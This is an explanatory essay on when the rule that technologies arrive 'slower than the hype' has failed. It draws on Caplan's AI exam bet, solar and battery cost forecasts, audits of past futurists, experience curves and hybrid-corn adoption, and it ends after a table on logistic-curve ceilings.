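# "Slower Than the Hype": When This Rule of Technology Forecasting Has Failed

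## What the rule says and how it can fail

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 in *AI Bet!* that no artificial intelligence would earn A's on five of six of his midterm exams by 30 January 2029. About three months later, a reader ran one of those exams through GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and Caplan gave its answers 73 points out of 100, an A.

Caplan had argued mostly from a general habit of mind. He estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies were "grossly overpromising and underdelivering," and he doubted that AI would be an exception. Many technology forecasters reason the same way. They follow the slower-than-hype rule, which assumes that a technology will arrive or spread later than its promoters predict. The rule doesn't specify how much later, so anyone who wants a date has to estimate the delay.

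That number now matters a good deal for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of capability or effect. These forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters discount the claims of the companies that build AI by different amounts. The "AI as normal technology" thesis, for example, relies on the slow spread of earlier inventions such as electricity.

### Amara's law

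The best-known related rule is Amara's Law, named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American systems engineer who became president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. It holds that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but its origin is less certain. Matt Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* includes an account by Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo thought the saying probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He said Amara never named the law and was a little uncomfortable that others had.

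Amara may not have been the first to state the rule. In 1965 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that made the same point, with one year as the short run and five or ten as the long run. Bill Gates's 1996 version used two years and ten years, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations. Saffo had come across vaguer versions of the idea dating from the early 1900s.

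The law can't be tested unless it specifies how many years the short and long runs last. Otherwise any result after five years fits, since a disappointing technology can be counted as still in its short run and an astonishing one as already in its long run. Ridley did give figures. He said people expect too much over the first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and about the right amount at fifteen. He supported this with a handful of well-chosen cases but no count of how often it held.

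The slower-than-hype rule is only the first half of Amara's law. The second half is that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects, and a forecaster who keeps applying the discount long after the early excitement has died down makes this mistake. Ridley's example is the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

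### Why forecasters trust it

Promoters usually have something to sell. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, spent more than 15 years and about $500 million on the Picturephone, a video telephone, according to Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022). When the company released an improved model in 1970, its officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The actual number in 1975 was in the hundreds. But salesmanship can't fully explain the forecast, because AT&T lost its own money on it.

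A successful demonstration had encouraged optimism about the Picturephone. *Our love affair with the videophone* reports that nearly 700 people filled in a survey after trying it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. Most rated it highly, and 45 percent saw a need for one at home. Visitors could judge the picture but not what it would take to install the device in a house. The 1970 model needed an amplifier every mile and three pairs of wires to the exchange, where an ordinary telephone needed one pair, and it had no long-distance service. A. Michael Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, called the technology an impressive success and the service a market failure. Programmers joke about the same gap between a working demonstration and a finished product, saying that the first 90 percent of the code takes 90 percent of the time and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Lipton (2022),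 in *Laws and Laughs*, credits the joke to Tom Cargill.

The customer's organisation can delay even a finished product. In his 2026 Digitopoly column *Amara’s Law*, the economist Shane Greenstein lists the obstacles: procurement, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their existing routines. A technology needs new skills, equipment, rules and organisation before it delivers its benefits. Economists call these complementary changes, and engineers tend to leave them out of the schedule. Greenstein's most telling example is VideaHealth, which sells dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists welcomed the help with diagnosis, but it did not persuade them to buy. They wanted the coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this only by watching dentists at work.

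Greenstein argues that both halves of Amara's law arise because technologists focus on the technology and neglect the economy it enters. They first overlook the friction, and later overlook the effects that accumulate once firms have worked through it. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of sending music over a network, and Napster, the file-sharing service, showed that people wanted to get music that way. Licences, payment systems and a legal market took far longer to develop, and streaming reorganised the whole industry when it finally combined them.

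There is also a psychological reason, which applies even when nobody is selling anything. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even after years of missed deadlines. This is called the planning fallacy. According to Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy, or How I Ever Get Anything Done* (2021), they ignore how similar projects turned out in the past. The standard remedy is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, and check how often the outcome in question occurred in it.

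The forecast then depends on the choice of reference class. Caplan's was new technologies in general. Matthew Barnett, who took the other side of the bet, looked at the recent path of one technology. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he pointed out that ten years earlier a computer usually could not produce a coherent answer to an economics question at all. Caplan saw ChatGPT's D on the exam as another case of a product falling short of its publicity, while Barnett saw it as one step in a rapid improvement. Both classes were reasonable. Caplan's covered far more cases, but it could not reflect how fast this particular technology was improving.

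### Four things a forecast may be about

"When will it arrive?" can mean at least four things. The earliest is usually the capability milestone, the first time a technology does a stated thing, such as earning an A on Caplan's exam, whether or not anyone uses it. The second is a product going on sale. In 2006 the technology columnist David Pogue answered "Probably never" when readers asked when Apple would make a mobile phone, and the iPhone went on sale the next year. The third is adoption, a person's or organisation's decision to use the technology. The adoption rate is the share of people or organisations that have made that decision, and AT&T's figure of 100,000 subscribers was an adoption forecast. The fourth is intensity of use, or how much adopters use the technology, together with the resulting economic effect.

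A technology can reach a capability milestone decades before it is widely adopted or has much effect. Caplan's 95 percent was his estimate of how often technologies fail to deliver what people promised, which depends mostly on adoption and effect, but he applied it to a capability milestone. One reader commented on his post that exam results might be a poor guide to what an AI could do in a job, which may be true, but the bet was about exams.

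Human genetics shows how widely the answers can differ within one field. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Francis Collins (2010) looked back on the decade since the first survey of the human genome, a project he had helped to lead. The cost of reading DNA had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. If it had followed Moore's law, the observation that the price of computing power halves roughly every two years, it would have fallen only about 32-fold over ten years. Check Hayden (2014) wrote in *The $1,000 Genome* that sequencing kept pace with Moore's law for a while, then improved much faster from about 2007. Anyone who had discounted the speed of sequencing on principle would have been badly wrong.

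In medicine, discounting the hype would have improved forecasts. Collins called the clinical consequences "modest" and conceded that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Seven years later, *Falling giants and the rise of gene editing* still found the benefits limited and the revolution slower than many had first envisioned.

Collins had also made his own list of predictions for 2010, and in that year he judged that all of them had come true, with caveats. Critics writing in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* argue that his forecasts failed. Collins had predicted that predictive tests would be "available" for a dozen conditions and that many family doctors would "begin" to practise genetic medicine, which are claims about availability and early adoption. The critics were judging the promise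 that genomics would transform medical care by 2010, which is a claim about effect. They have the stronger case on that promise, and Collins's own account of the decade supports them.

### What counts as a failure

In the cases that follow, the rule fails only if a skeptic made a dated forecast and the outcome, also dated, came clearly sooner. A skeptic's forecast is a prediction, or a stated "not before", from someone who expected the technology to be slow or to fail. Each case also needs a comparison with the promoter's forecast, the dated prediction of people who expected speed. Fast progress alone doesn't count against the rule, so although sequencing costs fell faster than Moore's law, they are a failure of the rule only if a particular person made a dated forecast of slower progress.

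The rule fails only if a technology arrives on or ahead of its promoters' schedule. Suppose promoters predict five years, a skeptic predicts thirty, and the technology takes ten. The skeptic discounted the promoters' forecast too heavily, but the rule held because the technology still came later than the promoters had predicted.

Solar power meets the harder standard. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose projections energy modellers rely on, projected 294 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world passed that level more than a decade early. Between 1998 and 2010 the agency had predicted growth of 16 to 32 percent a year, while the actual average was 38 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. Over ten years, growth of 19 percent a year multiplies capacity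 by nearly six, and growth of 38 percent multiplies it by 25. Solar outgrew even the most optimistic scenarios of 2007 to 2010, which were published by Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group. For renewable energy as a whole, the optimists did a little better. RenewEconomy's *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all* identifies the most aggressive projections, including Greenpeace's, as the exception to the general underestimate.

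Caplan's bet is a less clear case. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He wrote this schedule only after the result, but it fits the terms of the bet. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted, but he did not concede, because the bet required five A's and he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. He suspected at first that his blog post had leaked into the model's training data, so he tested GPT-4 on an exam for a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it got the highest score in the class.

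The promoters had also been wrong. Shortly before the bet, Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that existing AI could already beat most of their economics students, but ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 when Caplan tested it. Tabarrok's claim became true about three months later, at least on Caplan's exams. The rule technically held, since the technology arrived later than a promoter had said, but the skeptic's discount was still wrong by years.

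Forecasts about economic effect are harder to state precisely, and a wager from August 2026 shows how much drafting it takes to prevent later arguments about what each side predicted. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per head, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it does not. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession cannot trigger a payout, and only human beings count in "per head". Moll and Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000, odds at which the two sides break even on average if explosive growth has a 20 percent chance.

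### Two traps in the record

Most people know old forecasts from quotations, and some of the most popular ones are fake. Charles Duell, the American commissioner of patents, did not say in 1899 that everything that can be invented had been invented. In his report that year he asked Congress to help improve the patent system, as *Poor Predictions about Technology* shows from the text. Pogue found no evidence that Bill Gates ever said 640 kilobytes of memory was enough for anybody. Gizmodo's *7 famous quotes about the future that are actually fake* lists several more. The fake Duell and Gates quotations both make doubters look more foolish than they were.

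The genuine quotations also mislead, because compilers start from technologies that succeeded and look back for someone who scoffed. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, held that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. According to EBSCO's *Clarke's three laws*, he supported this with a long list of technologies that people had once dismissed, including photography. Such a list cannot support "very probably", which would require counting every time a senior scientist called something impossible, including correct judgments such as those about perpetual motion. Selective examples can also make promoters look worse than a full count might, as jokes about flying cars do. Caplan gave no list to support his 95 percent. Avoiding this bias requires gathering forecasts before looking up their outcomes.

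The other trap is timing. Diffusion, the spread of adoption through a population, typically follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off as it nears a ceiling. During the slow stretch, a technology can grow quickly and still be easy to dismiss. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose ninefold between 2010 and 2016, from 0.15 percent to 1.3 percent, but a skeptic could fairly have called it negligible in both years. Ridley describes a similar pattern with steam. Richard Trevithick built a locomotive in 1802, but by 1814, when George Stephenson began work on his own, most people had given up on the idea.

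A skeptic can be right every year for decades and be wrong at the one moment when it matters. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a parable on Astral Codex Ten. A queen keeps advisers to warn her about a volcano. Some study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm, while the others always answer that it will not erupt. Over the centuries the second group gets all the promotions, and then the volcano erupts. Alexander also describes a "Futurist" who answers every technology press release with a no. He has the best score of any forecaster, yet he could be replaced by a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting". Alexander adds that if ten experts all privately rely on the same rule of thumb, their agreement should count as only one opinion, and a listener who counts it as ten will be far too sure.

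A long delay does not mean that takeoff is near. AT&T tried video telephones again in the early 1990s, and they did not catch on then either. Video calling eventually became common, on computers and mobile phones that people had bought for other reasons. A skeptic who had been right in 1975 and again in the 1990s could not have told from that record when to stop being skeptical.

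## Old forecasts checked against what happened

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The list is better evidence than a collection of famous quotations because Kahn and Wiener gave every item the same deadline and couldn't later drop the ones that proved wrong.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded the list after the deadline had passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities marked each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (for "what were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average mark was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the hundred passed.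 The judges gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest marks to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields.

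In 1967, Kahn and Wiener expected about twice as many of the hundred innovations on their main list to arrive by 2000 as did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims that these innovations would arrive by then. They also denied that their book was an attempt to predict anything, but Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that they meant the figure. He did so because they had added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one, or a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier still.

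### Right by whose rule?

The largest effort of this kind began at the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the department's contractor first verified 310 forecasts, then went through 300 documents for a larger second round. Members of that team published their analysis in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). They counted a forecast as right if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013.

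About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14 percent of those looking further ahead. The drop in accuracy is larger than these figures suggest, because the test allows distant forecasts a larger error. A two-year forecast has to fall within about seven months of its date, while a twenty-year forecast can be off by six years.

Military forecasts scored far higher over an even longer period when Kott and Perconti (2018) checked them in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works, most of them written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 for false to 1 for true, with partial credit in between, and the average was 0.76.

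Most of the gap between 14 percent and 76 percent probably comes from different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so anything that arrived early counted as a success. If someone in 1996 predicted a guided shell for 2020 and an army had one ready in 2005, they would mark the forecast right. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because they allow an error of 30 percent of the forecast horizon, which is about seven years here, and the shell arrived fifteen years early. Kott and Perconti also set a lower bar, accepting a tested prototype anywhere in the world, a product on sale, or a system in experimental use. They did so deliberately, since armies often don't buy a new weapon until a war makes them need it. Their 0.76 therefore measures whether capabilities were reached and is almost no evidence about adoption.

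They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". That makes the score a little harsh on cautious writers. Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. Peters and another writer expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft, while Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles.

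Forecasts about information technology still did better than forecasts about physical technology after the change of rules. Kott and Perconti sorted their statements into 38 about gathering, moving and attacking information and 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. The information group averaged 0.87 and the physical group 0.65. Sensing did best, at 0.95, and weapons fired at a visible target did worst, at 0.50. Albright had found the same split in a list written a generation earlier. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't explain why from their data. Albright guessed that computing already had steady trends in 1967, with rising capability and falling cost, which a forecaster could extend.

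### The same futurist at 86 percent and 7 percent

Professional futurists have the most to gain from a generous scoring rule. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, is probably the best-known example. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct".

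The software engineer Dan Luu graded each prediction on the list that Diamandis had cited, exactly as Kurzweil had written it, and Kurzweil scored 7 percent. Luu graded the other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists just as strictly. Among those whose predictions were clear enough to grade, Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent.

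Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong gave Kurzweil scores in between. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that they rated his 1999 predictions for 2009 and, later, his predictions for 2019. For 2009, about as many predictions were true or weakly true as were false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. *Assessing Kurzweil*, the write-up of the earlier round, called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Luu objects that the volunteers skipped questions as they pleased. He also reports that when he averaged the marks for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of 105 came out as "true".

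Luu was the only judge and was strict about wording, so his numbers also need some caution. His audit is still the most useful of the three because he explained the reasoning behind each grade, which lets readers challenge his judgments.

Luu attributes the misses to Kurzweil's belief that progress speeds itself up, and shows him rounding the data to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would soon be growing by more than a year every year, so that by about 2011 people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. That trend was not in the data. The real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure came largely from poorer countries catching up.

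Karnofsky wanted a fairer sample of amateurs, so he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to collect the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than their forecasts. Of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong, Clarke 129 right and 148 wrong, and Heinlein 19 right and 41 wrong. Another 69 were ambiguous or near misses, and Karnofsky left them out of the percentages. Luu thinks a near miss should count as a miss. Counting all 69 as misses lowers Asimov's score from 44 percent to 35, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28.

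Most of these predictions had no date, so Arb filled in each writer's average horizon, which makes them poor evidence about timing. But Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effect on the economy and culture, and all three writers did better on the first kind. On capability, Asimov was right 73 percent of the time (11 of 15), Clarke 51 percent and Heinlein 41 percent. Subtracting those predictions from the totals leaves success rates of 32, 40 and 19 percent for the predictions about the economy and culture.

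Luu also looked at Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets settled by then, mostly by taking the safe side when other people said something rash. Luu admired the discipline but pointed out that a person who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. A few months later, Caplan bet against an AI passing his exams.

### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner sells the Hype Cycle, a chart of how technologies mature that businesses have used for decades to decide whether to buy early or wait. It amounts to Amara's law drawn as a curve. In the chart, a technology starts with an "Innovation Trigger", climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", falls into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and then recovers along a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity".

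Gartner places named technologies on its hype cycle every year, so its old forecasts can be checked against what happened. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, noticed that nobody seemed to have done this and went through twenty years of charts. Machine Learning Times republished his findings as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), many technologies died and some problems took far longer to solve than anyone had expected, which fits the slower-than-hype rule. But Gartner's charts also missed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. For example, the technology writer David Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, without ever having passed through a peak.

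Mullany came to believe that the typical technology doesn't follow the hype cycle at all, and that people remember it doing so because the story is satisfying. *The Economist* reached a similar view in 2024. According to Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, its journalists estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. By that estimate, a manager who expects a disappointing technology to recover will usually be wrong. A lack of hype isn't a reliable sign of failure either, since a manager who treated it as one might have missed the smartphone.

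### Which way the errors ran

To test the slower-than-hype rule, a scorer has to record whether each event came earlier or later than predicted. A count of right and wrong forecasts doesn't show the direction of the errors.

Most of these audits can't show that because of their design. When Kahn and Wiener said that something would exist by 2000, the forecast counted as correct whether the technology came in 1970 or in 1999, so their list could only be wrong by expecting too much. A technology that arrived without being on the list doesn't affect the score. Kott and Perconti admit this about their own study. They call a missed technology "just as serious" as a false prediction, but they didn't count any. Their sample included some skeptics' forecasts, such as O'Hanlon's view that networks would not have the capacity to carry images around the battlefield, but they chose not to compare forecasters,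 so the skeptics have no separate score.

| Audit | What it covers | What counted as right | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 forecasts, 33 years ahead | Average mark of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45%; computing and communication about 80% | Can only show forecasts that were too early |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts from government, industry and universities | Within 30% of the horizon, either side | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Recorded: even |
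| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts, 20–30 years ahead | Ready, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 0.76; information 0.87, physical 0.65 | Not recorded |
| Luu | Well-known futurists | True as written | 3–10% | Mostly too early |
| Karnofsky | Three science-fiction writers, 30 or more years ahead | Clearly right, with ambiguous cases left out | 32–47% | Not recorded |

Fye and colleagues did record the direction of the errors, and their results don't fit the rule. Forecasters overestimated how long an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. If that holds generally, adding a few years to every forecast would make as many worse as it improved.

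There are two reasons to be careful with that finding. A predicted event that never happened has no error in years, so it was presumably left out of the comparison, and leaving out such cases makes forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were. The sample also mixed promoters with other people who write about technology in government, industry and universities. The slower-than-hype rule is about promoters, and it can be true of them even if forecasters as a whole predict dates that are too late as often as too early.

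The evidence on promoters is thinner but tends to support the rule. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil "too aggressive overall". Kay (1998), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, looked back at the 1967 forecasts and found that extending the then-recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have led people to expect far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception, where they would have expected too little. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives impressions rather than a count, says futurists tend to be right about what is feasible but too optimistic about dates, while respectable opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible.

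In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody had asked a control group the same questions at the time, so it is impossible to tell a good forecaster from one who made easy predictions. Many forecasts are also too vague to grade. In the second round of the Pentagon project, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts and checked 1,055.

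Most of these complaints don't apply to energy forecasts. Engineers measure capacity in gigawatts and cost in dollars, official bodies publish new projections every year, and both sides' numbers are on the record.

### Solar power

In 2010, the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 294 gigawatts of solar by 2030. The world had roughly 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, about 17 of which it had installed that year. Reaching 294 would take fewer than 13 gigawatts a year, so the projection implied that a booming industry would install less per year, on average, than it already had in 2010. In 2016 alone, installers added about 75 gigawatts.

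In 2017 the Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra put the agency's successive outlooks on a single chart, which showed the same error repeated. Each edition started from a higher level of annual installations than the last, because the industry had grown, and then projected that installations would stay roughly flat, while actual installations kept rising.

The agency defends its outlooks by saying they are scenarios that show where existing and announced policies would lead, not forecasts. Governments did then adopt more generous policies than the scenarios assumed, which excuses a miss or two. But that doesn't explain why the outlooks kept erring in the same direction for well over a decade, or why the agency didn't allow for policies that had kept getting stronger. Ministries and investors also used the numbers as forecasts.

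### The experience curve

A forecaster in 2010 could have used a much older method. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. The pattern turned up later in many other industries, and people now call it the experience curve:

c = c0 · (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x0 is the total output up to some starting date and c0 is the unit cost on that date. By the time total output has reached x, the unit cost has fallen to c. The exponent b sets how fast the cost falls as output grows. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if the cost falls 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

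If total output then rises a hundredfold, it doubles about 6.6 times. Since 0.8 to the power of 6.6 is about 0.23, the product would cost about 23 percent of what it did at the start.

The formula doesn't include time, so the date at which something becomes cheap depends on how fast output grows. The agency expected growth of 19 percent a year, and the actual rate was 38 percent. If total output grows at 19 percent, it doubles about every four years, and after ten years the cost has fallen to 57 percent of its starting level. At 38 percent, output doubles in a little over two years, and the cost after ten years is about 35 percent of its starting level. A forecaster who expects slow growth will therefore also expect expensive panels, which seem to justify the forecast of slow growth. In the real industry, cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the added demand made panels cheaper still.

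*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. All of them came from the large models that simulate energy, economy and climate together and that governments rely on for climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

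Compounded over the decade, the average model's projected decline put the cost of solar in 2020 at 77 percent of its 2010 level, and the most optimistic model's put it at a little over half. Solar cost about a fifth of its 2010 level by 2020.

A plain experience curve would have done better, though it would still have been too cautious. World solar capacity rose roughly eighteenfold in those ten years. If costs fell 20 percent with each doubling, they would have ended at about 39 percent of their starting level.

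Lithium-ion batteries followed a similar path. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline*, estimated that the price of a cell per unit of energy stored had fallen by about 97 percent since cells first went on sale in 1991, or about 20 percent for each doubling of the market's cumulative size.

### Why the trend line beat the experts

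A back-test is a fairer test of a forecasting method than fitting a curve to a technology already known to have succeeded. It gives the method only the data available at some past date, then compares its forecast with what followed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy and colleagues, 2013) back-tested several formulas on 62 technologies. The experience curve forecast best, and a simpler rule, that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because they predict the same cost trend when output grows at a steady rate.

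Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared such formulas with expert forecasts in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They took earlier expert estimates of the range of likely future costs for six energy technologies and made matching forecasts with the formulas, using only data from before each forecast date. They then checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central estimates were closer. But both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies.

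The experts knew far more about solar cells than a two-parameter formula can include, but their forecasts were less accurate, probably in part because of the kind of knowledge they had. An engineer can name a technology's current obstacles and perhaps two or three ways around them. Most of the savings over ten years come from improvements that nobody can name at the start, such as thinner wafers, faster machines and cheaper finance, so an expert who adds up only the known ones will underestimate the total. The trend line includes the others because it is based on the combined effect of all improvements so far. Meng and colleagues also found that experts tended to give narrower ranges, which made the actual outcome more likely to fall outside them.

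Many modellers also made the mistake of setting a minimum cost for solar in their models, and actual costs fell below it.

The curve is not a law of nature, and nobody has fully settled how much of it is due to learning by doing, since lower prices also increase sales and the formula doesn't separate cause from effect. The tests also favor technologies that succeeded, because they require a long run of cost data, which failed products don't have. Some technologies haven't followed the curve at all. Over the past 150 years, the price of coal, after inflation, has gone up and down without any lasting decline, despite enormous growth in output. Miners got better machines, but they also had to work deeper and poorer seams. A forecaster who assumed that coal would get 20 percent cheaper per doubling, because solar did, would have been badly wrong. Nuclear power didn't get steadily cheaper with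 experience either.

A forecaster could have seen this difference in advance from the price histories alone, though. By 2010, the cost of solar panels had been falling since the 1970s, while the cost of coal had shown no long-term trend. It probably also helps that solar panels are small and identical, so a factory can make them by the million.

A forecaster who gets a cost trend right still has to work out what people will do with the cheaper product, which is harder. Patrick Dixon, the least inaccurate of the futurists Luu assessed, foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that people would have lots of them in every house.

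## How long past technologies took to spread

Economists have records, some going back two centuries, of how people adopted new products once they could buy them. Forecasters who expect a technology to spread slowly often rely on the finding that the average country adopted a major new technology about 45 years after its invention. That average combines technologies as different as steamships and the internet, and countries as different as Nigeria and the United States, so individual technologies show more clearly why adoption took as long as it did.

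### Hybrid corn

The best-documented case is hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of maize. It yields 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. G.H. Shull proposed the method in 1908, and in 1918 Donald Jones, at Connecticut's agricultural experiment station, worked out a practical way to produce the seed. In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace, who wrote in favor of hybrids in the farm press, said that nobody was selling such seed yet but that he was certain the revolution would come within 10 or 15 years. He counts as a promoter because he founded a seed company the next year.

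*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) reports that hybrids rose from 6 percent of Iowa's corn land in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, the first and last years of Wallace's forecast window. His forecast looks worse for Georgia, where hybrids reached 10 percent of corn land only around 1948.

Griliches pointed out that for years Southern farmers had no suitable hybrid corn to adopt, which helps explain why they seem slow on this record. Breeders had to develop separate strains for each climate, and seed companies went first to where they could sell the most. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

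Farmers who did have the seed still switched at different speeds. To compare them, Griliches fitted the records of 31 states to the logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is its ceiling. The number b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows at a rate of b · P · (1 − P/K) a year, which is small when P is near zero or K.

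The formula can be rearranged as ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, a straight line with slope b. P/(K − P) is 1/9 at 10 percent of the ceiling and 9 at 90 percent, which is 81 times as large, so the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b. That climb took a little over four years in Iowa, where b was 1.02, nearly ten in Kansas, where it was 0.45, and about thirteen in Tennessee, where it was 0.34.

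Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that most of that difference was due to how much money farmers stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so a farmer on rich land gained more bushels per acre, and a farmer with more acres gained more in total. Even in Iowa, almost every farmer first tried hybrids on a small part of the land and then expanded.

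How long the spread took depends on the starting point. Iowa reached 90 percent in 1940, five years after it stood at 6 percent, 22 years after Jones's method and 32 years after Shull's proposal.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Griliches could estimate the ceilings because most states had nearly finished switching. He plotted each record on special graph paper and varied the ceiling, K, until the points fell on a straight line. He also threw out observations below 5 percent of the ceiling, where small measurement errors make a large difference, but those are the only observations a forecaster has at the start of a technology's spread.

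This is a serious problem because, while P is tiny compared with K, the curve is almost exactly exponential, P = K · e^(a + bt). K and e^a appear only as a product, so halving the ceiling K and doubling e^a gives almost the same early curve. The table compares two invented products that both start with 0.1 percent of the population and have a b of 0.7, but one levels off at 8 percent and the other at 80 percent.

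| Year | Ceiling of 8% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.39% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 46% |
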